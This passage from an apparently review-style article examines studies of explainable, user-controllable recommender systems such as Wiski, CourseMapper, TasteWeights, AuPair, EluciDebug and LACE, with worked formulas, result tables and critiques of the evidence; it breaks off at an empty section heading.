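The gap in learning is nearly three standard deviations, which is implausibly large for the effect of a window that opens by itself. The groups were small, and the two students who spent by far the longest on the later pages both learned very little. The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

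Even so, the two experiments suggest that students' opinions are a poor substitute for testing what they learned. Students in the first experiment liked the hints more but didn't learn more, while those in the second learned more from explanations they tended to rate lower. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) argue in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* that an explanation can make people feel they understand something when they don't. They recommend judging explanations against learning objectives.

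### Showing the learner model beside the recommendations

An open learner model can also serve as an explanation. If a student sees a low estimate for fractions next to a recommended fractions exercise, the reason for the recommendation is fairly obvious. Abdi and colleagues added such a model to an educational recommender in 2020. The model increased students' understanding of the recommendations, according to Ooge, Dereu and Verbert (2023) in *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact*.

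*RiPPLE* (2019) describes a similar platform that recommends practice activities and displays the learner model at the top of its main page. Students can switch between views of their current knowledge and how it has changed. Instructors can also use the model to find gaps in a class's knowledge.

More explanation doesn't always help. *Exploring the Need for Transparency in Educational Recommender Systems* describes a study of four versions of Mastery Grids, a practice system that recommends exercises. One version explained the recommendations in text, one with a visual display, one with both and one not at all. Students thought the recommendations were better with text or visuals alone than with both or neither.

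Students may also respond to having an explanation while paying little attention to its content. To test for this, Ooge, Kato and Verbert's *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* compared real explanations of recommended maths exercises with placebo explanations, which give no real reason for a choice, and with no explanations. In this experiment with 37 adolescents, real explanations increased initial trust, but the students differed in how much they cared about explanations.

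### Letting pupils change their estimated level

In their 2023 experiment, Ooge and colleagues let pupils change the estimate behind the recommendations. Their maths platform, Wiski, uses the Elo system, which originally rated chess players. Each pupil has a rating, and so does each exercise. The platform predicts the chance of a correct answer as

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((exercise rating − pupil rating) ÷ 400)).

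The system recommends exercises that the pupil has close to a 70% chance of answering correctly. For a pupil rated 1,500, these are exercises rated about 1,353. After each answer, the pupil's rating changes by 160 × (result − chance), where the result is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer to a 70% exercise therefore adds 48 points, and a wrong one subtracts 112. The exercise's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

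After every two exercises, pupils could use a slider to ask for easier or harder ones, which lowered or raised their rating by up to 10%. A pupil rated 1,500 could move between 1,350 and 1,650, so the slider could change the rating more than three correct answers would.

The analysis covers 71 pupils in Belgium aged 12 to 17, randomly assigned to three groups. The first had no slider, the second had the slider, and the third had the slider and a line chart showing how their answers and their use of the slider had changed their level. All three groups did six exercises and then filled in a questionnaire. The table shows how much higher the other two groups' average scores were than those of the group without a slider, on a seven-point scale.

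| Measure | Slider only | Slider and chart |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, single question | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Trust, average of several measures | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Perceived transparency | 0.29 | 1.04 |

Only the differences in the last column were statistically significant. Giving pupils control made no clear difference to their trust unless they could also see its effects. No group saw the chart without the slider, so the chart might have worked just as well alone. Most pupils' ratings also rose during the session, so the chart mostly showed good news. Ooge and colleagues think this may be why pupils who saw it felt the platform was more on their side. A chart of falling ratings might have had the opposite effect.

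The pupils' comments suggest that the slider also helped them reflect on the recommendations. Those with a slider mentioned whether the exercises suited their level about twice as often as those without, and some questioned whether an algorithm could judge their maths as well as a teacher. The experiment did not test whether this reflection improved their maths.

### Previewing the effect of a choice

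The chart in Wiski showed pupils what their choice had done. In *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents*, Ooge, Vanneste and colleagues (2025) developed a preview that pupils see before they choose. They worked on it through four small qualitative studies:

- a group discussion with three teachers and six people from educational technology companies;
- sessions in which six pupils in grades 8 to 11 thought aloud while using a prototype;
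- two focus groups with seven teachers and education specialists;
- think-aloud sessions with six seventh-graders using a revised version.

The early prototypes explained why the platform had chosen each exercise. The first six pupils tried one that showed each topic as a line, with its exercises as dots along it from easy to hard. A label marked the pupil's level, and highlighting showed that the recommended exercises were close to it. All six pupils found the dots unclear, at least initially, and two hadn't read the text above them. Five worked out that the recommendations depended on their past performance and level. Although the picture was accurate, it helped mislead the sixth about the algorithm. This pupil thought that the dots were other pupils and that the platform was comparing her or him with them, which is roughly how collaborative filtering works but not how this platform did.

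The teachers and specialists thought this explanation was too complex for pupils, who would have to do the exercises anyway. One said, "Students just want to know which exercises they should solve." But they thought teachers could use it to follow pupils' progress, find exercises of unsuitable difficulty, and explain to parents why their child had been given particular work.

Pupils and adults were more interested in the preview of how a pupil's level would change if they solved the recommended exercises correctly than in the explanation of why the platform had chosen those exercises, so the researchers dropped the explanation. In the revised version, the pupil moves a slider between easier and harder, and the preview changes immediately. Five of the six seventh-graders liked this version best. One had assumed that solving a set of exercises correctly would always raise them by a whole level,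 and learned from the preview that it would not.

The preview works like a forward-looking counterfactual explanation, similar to Tan and colleagues' list of the items that liking a video would add. However, the preview shows only the best case. The Elo formulas from Wiski illustrate this problem for a pupil rated 1,500.

| Exercise rating | Chance of a correct answer | Change if correct | Change if wrong |
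|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 85% | +24 | −136 |
| 1,353 | 70% | +48 | −112 |
| 1,500 | 50% | +80 | −80 |

A preview that showed only the gains would make the hardest exercise look more than three times as rewarding as the easiest. If the pupil's rating is accurate, though, the average change is zero for all three exercises, because larger gains come with a greater chance of failure. Ooge and colleagues suggest also showing the possible decline or the change that similar pupils typically achieve. They acknowledge that a preview may stop motivating pupils once they realise its goals are out of reach.

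These studies are useful for finding out what confuses people and what they would like, but only twelve pupils took part. The seventh-graders also read Dutch slowly, which may partly explain why they preferred pictures to text. Nobody measured whether the preview led pupils to practise more or learn more.

### CourseMapper: control over the profile, the algorithm or the results

CourseMapper, an online course platform from the University of Duisburg-Essen, recommends YouTube videos and Wikipedia articles to go with lecture slides. In *Investigating the Effects of Different Levels of User Control*, Ul Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026) point out that the open learner models in earlier educational recommenders, including the one used by Abdi and colleagues, let students view the models but not change them. CourseMapper has students build their own models. It picks out up to five main concepts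 on a slide, and students mark the ones they don't understand. It then searches for material on those concepts and selects the results whose text is closest to them in meaning.

The researchers recruited 184 adults through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and randomly assigned 46 to each of four groups. Everyone chose a short course in Python, nutrition or English, marked concepts they didn't understand and received video recommendations. The groups differed in what else they could do:

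- **Basic:** nothing more.
- **Profile:** add, remove or switch off concepts, and change how much each one counted.
- **Algorithm:** choose between four recommendation algorithms and change how the system ranked the videos.
- **Results:** sort and save videos, and mark them as helpful or not.

Participants then rated the system. Trust is scored from 1 to 7 and the other measures from 1 to 5. The effect size, η², is the share of variation in scores that the difference between groups accounts for.

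| Measure | Basic | Profile | Algorithm | Results | p | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived control | 3.13 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.96 | 0.033 | 0.047 |
| Transparency | 3.51 | 3.74 | 3.56 | 3.68 | 0.518 | 0.012 |
| Trust | 4.84 | 4.97 | 4.89 | 4.72 | 0.965 | 0.002 |
| Satisfaction | 3.61 | 3.81 | 3.65 | 3.56 | 0.547 | 0.012 |
| Quality of recommendations | 3.64 | 3.83 | 3.64 | 3.63 | 0.659 | 0.009 |

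The profile group had the highest average on every measure, but the groups differed significantly only in perceived control (p = 0.033), and this is fairly weak evidence because five measures were tested. The only significant pairwise difference in perceived control was the profile group's 0.55-point lead over the results group (p = 0.030). Its 0.38-point lead over the basic group could be chance (p = 0.232).

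Ul Ain and colleagues conclude that letting users build and refine their profile is enough to give them a positive view of the system, and that other controls mainly reinforce that view. The results fit this conclusion but don't establish it. Every group could control the profile by marking concepts, so there was no comparison group without that control, and participants may simply have liked the videos. Groups of 46 are also too small to detect modest benefits reliably. The experiment suggests that the extra controls made no large difference to trust or satisfaction in a half-hour session.

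Participants' written answers were more favorable to the controls. In the results group, 34 of the 46 people said, when asked, that control had influenced their trust, yet that group had the lowest average trust score. The question encouraged them to credit the controls. Across all participants, those who felt more in control also reported more trust (a correlation of 0.57), but people who like a system may rate everything about it highly. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is a better test of what the controls did.

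CourseMapper selects videos based on the concepts a user has marked, then orders them by six factors. The default weights of these factors are based on a survey of 102 people. Similarity to the user's preferences has a weight of 17%, while a video's views and likes on YouTube together have 36%. A user who increases the weight of a concept could therefore still find a popular video on another concept at the top. One participant in the profile group wrote that the recommendations were "purely based on concepts you are trying to understand," which is only partly true under the default settings. The algorithm group could see and change the ranking weights, but on average they rated the system's transparency slightly lower than the profile group did.

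The four kinds of control also differ in how they affect the recommendations. Changing the profile or the algorithm produces new recommendations, while sorting only rearranges the current ones. Ul Ain and colleagues describe the "helpful" button as feedback that could improve later recommendations, but they didn't test whether it did. These limits may be why the results group felt no more in control than the basic group.

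### Steering towards work that is too easy

A pupil who keeps asking for easy exercises may stop learning, which is more serious than the few minutes a participant wastes by asking CourseMapper for the wrong videos. Ooge and colleagues warn that pupils could lower their level to get more answers right, or raise it to impress an inattentive teacher.

The Elo formulas show how this could happen. Suppose a pupil with an accurate rating of 1,500 uses the slider to lower it to 1,350. Wiski then recommends exercises rated about 1,200, which the pupil has an 85% chance of getting right. At the lowered rating, the predicted chance is only 70%, so the rating rises by about 24 points per exercise on average. But the slider reappears after every two exercises, so the pupil can keep lowering the rating. The exercises' ratings also fall when pupils solve them more often than predicted, so one pupil's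 understated rating can make exercises look easier than they are for other pupils.

Most pupils in the 2023 experiment didn't do this. They usually raised their level further after a successful pair of exercises, and rarely raised it after an unsuccessful one. But they did only six exercises, in a research session where nothing depended on their scores. In the 2025 study, one seventh-grader wanted to choose easier exercises until an encouraging message appeared, and said that "otherwise you always choose easier".

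The final design from 2025 removes part of the problem with a slider that changes the difficulty of the next exercises but not the estimate of the pupil's level. With Wiski's formulas, a correct answer to the exercise rated 1,200 would then add only 24 points, because the formulas would still predict that a pupil rated 1,500 would get it right. The pupil can choose easier exercises without distorting the estimate, though they still miss the harder practice.

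*Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a meta-analysis of tutoring systems in American schools, concludes that systems offering students choices improve learning, partly because the hints students request have a significant benefit. But it also cites evidence that students who manage their own learning poorly may request hints rapidly to get the answers without engaging with the material. Students who most need suitable exercises may therefore be less likely than others to choose them.

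## Experiments that separate seeing the model from changing it

The Wiski experiment could not separate the effect of the chart from that of the slider. Doing so requires some people who can only look, some who can only make changes, some who can do both, and some who can do neither. In 2012, Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues reported such an experiment in *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*, using TasteWeights, a system that recommends music based on what a person's Facebook friends like.

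### How TasteWeights uses friends' likes

TasteWeights chooses bands and musicians in two steps:

1. It gives each friend a weight. Friends who share more likes with the user get more weight, after allowing for how much music each of them likes.
2. It scores each band by adding up the weights of the friends who like it, leaving out bands the user already likes.

Suppose Ana has a weight of 0.6, Ben 0.4 and Carla 0.3. A band that only Ana likes scores 0.6, so it ranks below a band that Ben and Carla both like, which scores 0.7. If the user lowers Carla's weight to 0.1, the second band's score drops to 0.5 and the band Ana likes ranks first.

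Users can also change the weights of their own likes, which all start at 0.5 because Facebook doesn't record how much someone likes a band. Changing these weights alters the user's calculated similarity to each friend, which in turn changes the scores.

TasteWeights normally displays all this as a graph, with links from the user's likes to their friends and from the friends to the recommendations. Users can change the weights while looking at the graph. For the experiment, Knijnenburg and colleagues put adjusting the weights and viewing the graph in separate stages. In the control stage, some of the 267 participants adjusted the weights of their likes, some adjusted the weights of their friends, and the rest skipped the stage. In the inspection stage, participants saw either a plain list of ten recommendations or the full graph, which made six groups in total. Everyone then rated the recommended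 bands from 1 to 5 stars and answered questions about the system.

### What the graph and the controls changed

The full graph and the controls each independently made the system easier to understand. In the researchers' statistical model, people who understood the system better felt more in control, and people who felt more in control thought the recommendations were better. Feeling in control and thinking the recommendations were better were both associated with greater satisfaction with the system. In total, the graph raised satisfaction by 0.409 standard deviations (p = 0.001).

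The experiment supports some parts of this chain better than others. The researchers decided who saw the graph, so it is reasonable to credit the graph with the extra satisfaction. But participants rated their understanding, sense of control and satisfaction in the same questionnaire, and someone who simply liked the music might have rated all three highly.

The graph also led people to say they already knew more of the recommended bands, although it didn't affect which bands the system recommended. A friend's name may have reminded them of hearing the band at that friend's house, or they may have felt they ought to know the band. Recognising bands made participants feel more in control but less satisfied, probably because familiar recommendations are less useful.

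At MovieLens, a graph of neighbours' ratings and similarity had made people less willing to see a film than no explanation did. The two studies measured different things, but one likely reason TasteWeights did better is that it shows people the user knows. A user can judge whether a friend's taste in music is worth following, but not an anonymous neighbour's.

The star ratings come closest to measuring whether the adjustments improved the recommendations.

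| What participants adjusted | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.267 |
| Weights of their likes | 3.146 |
| Weights of their friends | 3.384 |

The gap between the two kinds of control was statistically significant (p = 0.031) but only a quarter of a star. People who adjusted their likes found the system easier to understand than people who adjusted nothing, yet rated the music it recommended slightly lower. Adjusting friends may work better because users know things about their friends' taste that a count of shared likes doesn't capture.

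Participants made all their adjustments before the inspection stage, so they could not trace a bad recommendation to a friend and then lower that friend's weight. Knijnenburg and colleagues separated the stages to measure each effect by itself, and left scrutability, in the sense of finding and correcting mistakes, for later research.

### Sliders with and without explanations

*Controllability and Explainability in a Hybrid Social Recommender System* (Tsai, 2019), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Pittsburgh, describes Relevance Tuner+, which recommends people to meet at an academic conference and lets users work with controls and explanations together. The system scores each person on several kinds of similarity to the user, such as the topics they write about and the co-authors who connect them. Each kind has a slider from 0 to 10 that starts at 5. The system multiplies the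 similarity score by the slider's value divided by 5, so moving the co-authorship slider to 8 raises a score of 10 to 16. It then ranks people by their total.

A coloured bar shows how much each kind of similarity contributes to a person's total. An icon beside the bar opens more detailed explanations, such as a diagram of the co-authors who link the user to that person.

In one experiment, 33 conference attendees used the system both with and without the explanation icon. The sliders worked the same way in both versions. Participants thought the version with explanations explained its recommendations better, but they also found it harder to use and felt less in control, even though their actual control was the same. Tsai suggests that the extra information may have overwhelmed them. All but one participant used the sliders in the version with explanations, while only 17 opened an explanation.

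*The effects of controllability and explainability in a social recommender system* (Tsai and Brusilovsky, 2020) also reports a later experiment that tested all four combinations on 50 graduate students. With each version, the students first chose four possible academic advisers and then four guest speakers with varied research interests. Tsai treated the people they chose as the right answers and calculated how close to the top of the list they were. The last row of the table gives this ranking score for the speaker task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other rows are average questionnaire scores.

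| Measure | Neither | Sliders | Explanations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt control | 4.84 | 5.66 | 5.18 | 5.94 |
| Perceived transparency | 4.16 | 4.81 | 5.66 | 5.74 |
| Satisfaction | 4.58 | 5.39 | 5.13 | 5.60 |
| Ranking score | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

This time, adding explanations to the sliders did not make students feel less in control. Before starting, the students opened explanations in a training session, which may have made the extra information easier to handle. The measure of how much control they felt was also poor. It combined four questions, including whether the layout was adequate, and the answers were so inconsistent with one another that Tsai dropped the measure from the final statistical model.

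The sliders improved the ranking score in the speaker task, while explanations without sliders did not. In the adviser task, the four versions did not differ significantly. Explanations don't reorder the list, so they could affect the score only by changing whom the students chose. Tsai observed that students with explanations looked further down the list, and choosing people from there lowers the score even if they are better choices.

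The most useful comparison is between sliders alone and sliders with explanations, because it tests whether explanations helped people use the same controls. The scores of 0.33 and 0.36 are too close to establish a benefit. Tsai reports a significant advantage on another ranking measure, but the averages were 0.07 and 0.08, each with a standard deviation of 0.06, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

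Even the benefit of the sliders is uncertain. People tend to choose from the top of a list, so moving someone to the top may make a student more likely to choose them, and that choice counts as a success for the sliders. Each version also used data from a different year of the same conference, with the same year assigned to each version for every student, so some of the differences between versions may come from differences in the data.

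Whether people use the controls also matters. In di Sciascio and Brusilovsky's study of a search system, the controllable version outperformed a simpler baseline when people used all the controls. But people who try every control may also be more skilled or more interested in the task.

### Teaching people how a recommender reasons

The TasteWeights and Relevance Tuner+ experiments asked people whether they felt they understood the system but didn't test whether they did. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested understanding with multiple-choice questions about AuPair, an internet radio system they had built.

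A listener starts an AuPair station by naming an artist. They can then rate songs, say what is wrong with one (for example, that it is too mellow), or set the station to favor or avoid music that people describe with a certain word. AuPair finds similar artists partly by comparing the words used to describe them, and distinctive words are more useful for this than common ones. "Merseybeat" (1960s pop from Liverpool) therefore steers a station better than "oldies". A listener who doesn't know this might choose "oldies" and wonder why the station has hardly improved.

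All 62 participants had a 15-minute lesson on using the controls. A randomly chosen group of 30 had another 15 minutes on how AuPair makes its choices. Participants then used AuPair for five days, creating at least three stations.

The group that had the extra lesson scored higher on the questions, both straight afterwards and five days later. The other group's scores didn't improve significantly with use, but their confidence did. Their average rating of how sure they were that they understood AuPair rose from 4.5 out of 7 on the first day to 5.25 on the last, almost the same as the 5.3 of the group that had the lesson. Researchers who asked people only whether they understood the system would have missed the difference in their scores.

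Better understanding did not clearly lead to better radio stations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with their playlists (p = 0.129), and satisfaction was not significantly related to scores on the final test. However, Kulesza and colleagues found that people whose understanding improved most during the five days were more likely to feel that adjusting the station had been worth the effort (p = 0.041). They also tended to be more satisfied, though this result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Both links were weak, with improvement in understanding accounting for about 7% of the variation in whether people thought the effort was worthwhile and 6% in satisfaction.

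The researchers randomly assigned who received the lesson, but not how much each person improved afterward. People who enjoyed AuPair may have paid closer attention to it and learned more as a result.

Only the listener can judge whether a song suits their taste, so Kulesza and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the recommendations. Listeners could still test it by rating songs chosen with and without their corrections, without knowing which were which. In the ELIXIR study, students did something similar, rating new recommendations after giving feedback.

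### Correcting the explanation itself

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) reports a later experiment that used a task with right answers. Participants trained a program, EluciDebug, to sort messages about hockey and baseball into the correct folders. EluciDebug isn't a recommender, but its users face the same problem of correcting a system that has learned something wrong.

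In explanatory debugging, the system explains its prediction and the user corrects it by changing the explanation. EluciDebug predicts a message's topic from the words in it and the number of messages already in each folder:

odds of hockey = (hockey messages ÷ baseball messages) × (how many times likelier each word is in hockey messages, multiplied together).

Suppose the two folders are the same size and the only informative word in a message is "Canadian", which is twice as likely to appear in a message about hockey as in one from the other folder. The odds are 2 to 1, so EluciDebug gives a 67% probability that the message is about hockey.

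The program shows each important word with a pair of bars, one for each topic. If the user drags the hockey bar for "Canadian" upwards until the word counts as four times as likely, the odds of hockey become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Users can also add words, remove them and undo any change to the list. Arrows and shading mark the predictions that have changed. The bars control the numbers in the calculation, so the explanation is faithful and a correction takes effect immediately.

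The program started with ten labelled messages, five for each topic. Forty participants used the full version of EluciDebug. Another 37 used a version that gave no explanations, and they could correct it only by labelling more messages. Both groups had half an hour. The table reports accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of predictions for a topic that are right with the share of that topic's messages that the program finds, and has a maximum of 1.

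| Measure | Labelling only | Editable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the program, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Accuracy using a short list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

During the experiment, both versions used a short list of words. People who could edit the explanations ended up with more accurate programs, and each of their actions improved accuracy about twice as much as an action by the group that only labelled messages. When the researchers later retrained the programs using every word, the label-only group had the more accurate programs, because it had labelled almost four times as many messages. But after the same number of actions, its programs were never more accurate. Editing explanations therefore seems most useful when examples are scarce or people have little time.

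The experiment is good evidence that people can improve a system by correcting its explanations. But it can't show how much of the improvement came from understanding, because the group that saw explanations also had a more powerful way to make corrections. Telling the program that "Canadian" suggests hockey can help it as much as labelling many messages, even if the person doesn't know how the program uses the word.

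Kulesza and colleagues also found that people who understood the program better tended to have more accurate programs (a correlation of 0.28 across both groups combined). The group with editable explanations did better on both measures, which could produce the correlation even if understanding made no difference within either group.

The test may also explain part of the gap in understanding. Only participants who had used the full version received a list of important words, like the one in the program, to help them answer. Even so, most people in both groups failed every question about the effect of folder size. The full version explained that effect, but users couldn't edit it directly as they could the words.

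### Explaining one recommendation or the whole feed

EluciDebug explained both individual predictions and the words it used in general. In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues compared these two kinds of explanation in Semantic Sanity, which recommends computer science papers. A local explanation gives two to four terms that help explain why a particular paper appeared. A global explanation lists the 80 terms that matter most to the user's whole feed. Users can adjust the importance of terms in either kind.

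The global list is much like a profile, and it can reveal errors that no single recommendation would. For example, a feed about misinformation on social media might give too much weight to terms about Covid and miss papers on other kinds of misinformation. Users can't read explanations for the missing papers, because those papers never appear, but the global list would show the Covid terms near the top.

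In the first of two experiments, 30 researchers spent up to 15 minutes improving a feed on a topic of their choice. Fifteen used the global and local explanations separately, and the other 15 used them together. Those with both were more confident that they could say how the feed should change to become more relevant (p = 0.015 against the global explanation alone and p = 0.030 against the local one alone), but neither result remained significant after correction for testing many hypotheses.

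One participant noticed from the global explanation that the feed favoured a particular author and lowered that term to see more work by others. This is scrutability in Kay's sense, since the participant found a belief in the model and changed it. But the experiment doesn't show whether such changes made the feeds better. Participants marked which of their final top ten papers were relevant, but Radensky and colleagues didn't use these judgements because they also depended on, for example, how many papers existed on the topic.

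The second experiment tested whether another 30 researchers could spot mistakes in ready-made feeds. They had to identify irrelevant papers in a feed and predict which relevant paper the system would wrongly rank low. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to either task, or to how confident participants were about improving the feed. On one of the two feeds, people with both explanations took longer to identify irrelevant papers. A follow-up study with time limits found no evidence that any kind of explanation made people better at spotting mistakes.

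Radensky and colleagues point out that computer scientists can often judge a paper from its title, so they may not have needed an explanation. The ready-made topics also removed much of the personal judgement involved in using a recommender.

### Does understanding the cause lead to better corrections?

These experiments don't establish that understanding the cause of a recommendation helps people make better corrections. It probably helps in some cases, because someone who knows that distinctive words steer AuPair better has a reason to choose "Merseybeat" over "oldies". But teaching people this sort of thing did not clearly improve their satisfaction, and adding explanations to the sliders in Relevance Tuner+ did not clearly improve the rankings.

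The evidence is better for giving people a control that acts directly on the cause of a problem. EluciDebug let people edit the words behind its predictions, and their corrections measurably improved its accuracy. Because users of such a system make corrections in the explanation itself, they don't need to work out which of several controls will fix the problem.

Users' sense of control is a poor substitute for measuring this. It fell in the smaller Relevance Tuner+ experiment although the sliders were the same. In CourseMapper, users with controls over their profile felt more in control than those with controls over the results, but did not rate the recommendations detectably higher. Feeling in control still matters, since people may stop using a system that makes them feel powerless.

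A direct test would give all participants the same controls but explain to only half of them why items were recommended. Each participant would then rate recommendations made with and without their corrections, mixed together and unlabelled. If explanations help people make better corrections, the corrections should raise ratings more in the group that received explanations.

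## Film and research profiles built from editable statements

In EluciDebug, editing an explanation changed the predictions because the program calculated them from the same numbers it displayed. On the same principle, some researchers have designed recommenders that condense a user's history into a short list of readable statements, then use those statements to choose items.

### The profile as the only route

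Crossing out "likes horror" does nothing if the profile page is only a summary and the system ranks items directly from the user's ratings. A designer can prevent this by using the history only to build the profile and ranking items from the profile alone. The profile then shows everything the ranking uses about the user, and edits can affect the recommendations because no second copy of a deleted belief remains elsewhere in the system. One way to check a design is to imagine two people with different histories but identical profiles. If the ranking depends on the history only through the profile, they get the same recommendations, apart from items they have already seen.

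Another approach is to look for readable concepts inside an existing recommender. In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to find concepts such as genre and popularity in the numbers a recommender had already learned. Designers can use these concepts to filter or promote items without changing the recommender. But the concepts are an interpretation of those numbers, so researchers have to test whether the interpretation is faithful.

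### From film ratings to statements

Balog and colleagues built a film recommender whose profile consists of sentences, for example that the user likes films tagged "twist ending", such as *A Pure Formality*. The tags are short labels that MovieLens users have attached to films. The system writes the profile in five steps:

1. **Rate each tag.** It rescales the user's ratings to run from −1 to +1, with 0 as neutral. The preference for a tag is the average rating of the films that have it.
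2. **Look for combinations.** For a pair of tags, it averages the ratings of films that have both and subtracts the preference for the first tag. The result shows how much the second tag changes the user's opinion.
3. **Discard weak evidence.** The user must have rated a minimum number of films with the tag, and the average must differ from zero by more than chance would explain.
4. **Choose a few statements.** It favours strong, well-supported preferences that divide the user's films into sizeable groups, so a tag found on nearly every film counts for little. After each choice, it gives priority to films that the earlier statements don't cover.
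5. **Put them into words.** It fills in templates with "especially if", "unless" or "if", and adds an example from the films the user has rated.

Balog and colleagues stopped at pairs because people can easily discuss what sort of science fiction they like, but not what sort of science fiction about space exploration they like.

The system scores a new film from the same preferences. Its formula puts films in the same order as this simpler one:

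score = popularity + sum of (preference × rarity) for each tag or pair of tags the film has.

Rarity is higher for tags that few films have, so matching an unusual taste counts for more. The optional popularity term depends on how many other people liked or disliked the film, and is the same for every user.

Suppose a user has rated eight science fiction films. The six that aren't about space exploration got 1 star each (−1), and the two that are got 5 stars each (+1). The preference for science fiction is (−6 + 2) ÷ 8 = −0.5. Films with both tags average +1, so the exception is worth 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. The profile reads "You don't like science fiction movies unless they are about space exploration." This example leaves out popularity, sets every rarity to 1, and skips step 3, which requires more than eight ratings.

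| New film | Original profile | Exception deleted | Whole statement deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction about space exploration | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Other science fiction | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Documentary about space exploration | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The documentary stays at 0 because the statement covers only one kind of science fiction. Editing the statement changes the score of every film it applies to, without retraining the system. The design also lets users overwrite a preference with +1 or −1.

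### Accuracy against collaborative filtering

Balog and colleagues first tested the system on 1,000 MovieLens users, hiding a fifth of their ratings and checking how highly it ranked the hidden films they had liked. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, it reached 0.228, compared with 0.359 for the best collaborative filter and 0.214 for recommending the most popular films to everyone. The test underestimates every method because it counts any film the user hasn't rated as a bad recommendation. Using readable statements still gave a score more than a third below the best, and this version used every statement that passed step 3, more than a user would want to read.

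The second test, run online, went better. Each of the 122 participants rated 20 to 80 films, checked five statements about their taste, and then rated 20 films drawn from several methods' recommendations. The table gives the ranking score for each method's top five.

| Method | Without popularity | With popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Five statements, all shown | 0.543 | 0.748 |
| All statements, only five shown | 0.663 | 0.782 |
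| Best collaborative filter tested | 0.624 | – |
| Most popular films for everyone | – | 0.721 |

Recommendations based on the five statements and film popularity beat those from the collaborative filter, but they were only slightly better than recommending the same popular films to everyone, so popularity accounted for much of their performance.

In the second row, the system also uses statements that the user never sees. This improves its film rankings, but a user who corrects the five visible statements can't change the hidden ones. When the system showed everything it used, its ranking score was 0.034 points lower with popularity and 0.12 points lower without it. A longer profile reduces this loss. Recommendations improved substantially as the number of statements rose from 5 to 15, and more slowly after that.

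### Statements that people rejected

Participants could accept a statement in full, accept part of it or reject it. They rejected the stated preference in 43% of the 417 statements about a single tag. Of the 143 statements about two tags, they accepted about a third in full, accepted only the first half of another third, and rejected the rest.

These rejection rates are high, given that every statement had passed a statistical test on the person's own ratings. Some tags may not have suited the films. In a fifth of the single-tag cases, people agreed with the preference but not with the example, even though they had rated that film about a day earlier. A tag may also have been a poor description of a real pattern. One sample profile includes a liking for films tagged "cheesy", such as *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, and someone could love those films without agreeing that they like cheesy ones.

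Balog and colleagues then replaced the rejected statements with the next-best candidates. When popularity was included, the score for the top five rose from 0.748 to 0.751. Without it, the score fell from 0.543 to 0.530. Neither change was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that corrections improved the recommendations, even though the edits fed directly into the ranking.

The test was unlikely to show a benefit from the corrections. Nobody checked the replacement statements, which may have been as wrong as the ones they replaced, and the system did not use people's confirmations of the other statements. Some of the rejected statements may also have been good predictors.

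### LACE and named research interests

LACE, which Mysore, Jasim and colleagues (2023) present in *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations*, doesn't need items that people have already tagged. It recommends research papers and other texts, and its profile is a list of named concepts such as "sentiment analysis". Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck, because the model has to pass its input through readable concepts before it makes a prediction. LACE works in four steps:

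1. A language model turns every sentence of the user's papers into a list of numbers. It does the same for every phrase in a large inventory of concepts, which had about 116,000 entries in one of the experiments.
2. LACE picks the concepts closest to the user's sentences. These form the profile.
3. It divides the sentences among the concepts using optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest overall match between two sets of points. It then averages the sentences under each concept. This average is the concept's "personalized value".
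4. It compares the sentences of a new paper with the values nearest to them, and ranks papers by how close the match is.

A user can select a concept to get papers only on that subject, or exclude it. Either choice switches groups of the user's sentences on or off. Users can also add, delete or rename concepts, which makes LACE regroup the sentences. An added concept gets its value from papers already in the user's history, so it can highlight a neglected interest but is less suited to an entirely new one. Mysore and colleagues consider finding papers on a new interest closer to a search problem.

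They simulated edits for 280 pairs of users and concepts. Selecting a concept raised a measure of its presence in the top 20 recommendations from 37% to 50%, and excluding it lowered the measure to 26%. Excluded concepts therefore kept much of their presence, probably because related concepts in the profile still brought in papers about them. Replacing a concept with a near-synonym made almost no difference to accuracy, as a user would expect.

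LACE does not quite pass the test of two people with identical profiles. Their concepts would have the same names but different sentences behind them, so they would get different recommendations. On papers from CiteULike, a site where researchers saved articles, LACE's ranking score for papers it had not seen in training fell from 29.4 out of 100 to 12.7 when it used only the concept names. Mysore and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed for a readable profile, not a fully transparent model. A user can tell roughly which part of their reading each name controls, but not exactly what LACE has learned from it.

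The other offline results depended on whether earlier users had saved the papers. These are the scores on the same CiteULike data:

| Situation | LACE | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Papers seen in training | 8.9 | 16.8 |
| Same papers, with LACE reordering a collaborative filter's top 100 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Papers not seen in training | 29.4 | 26.3 |
| No training on users' choices at all | 27.5 | 21.3 |

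Collaborative filtering can't recommend a paper that nobody has saved, so LACE has an advantage there because it uses the paper's text. For older papers, combining the two methods gave the best result. But the user's history then affects the recommendations through the collaborative filter as well as through the profile, because the filter picks the 100 candidates. Editing the profile can reorder these candidates but can't add a paper the filter left out.

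### Twenty researchers edit their profiles

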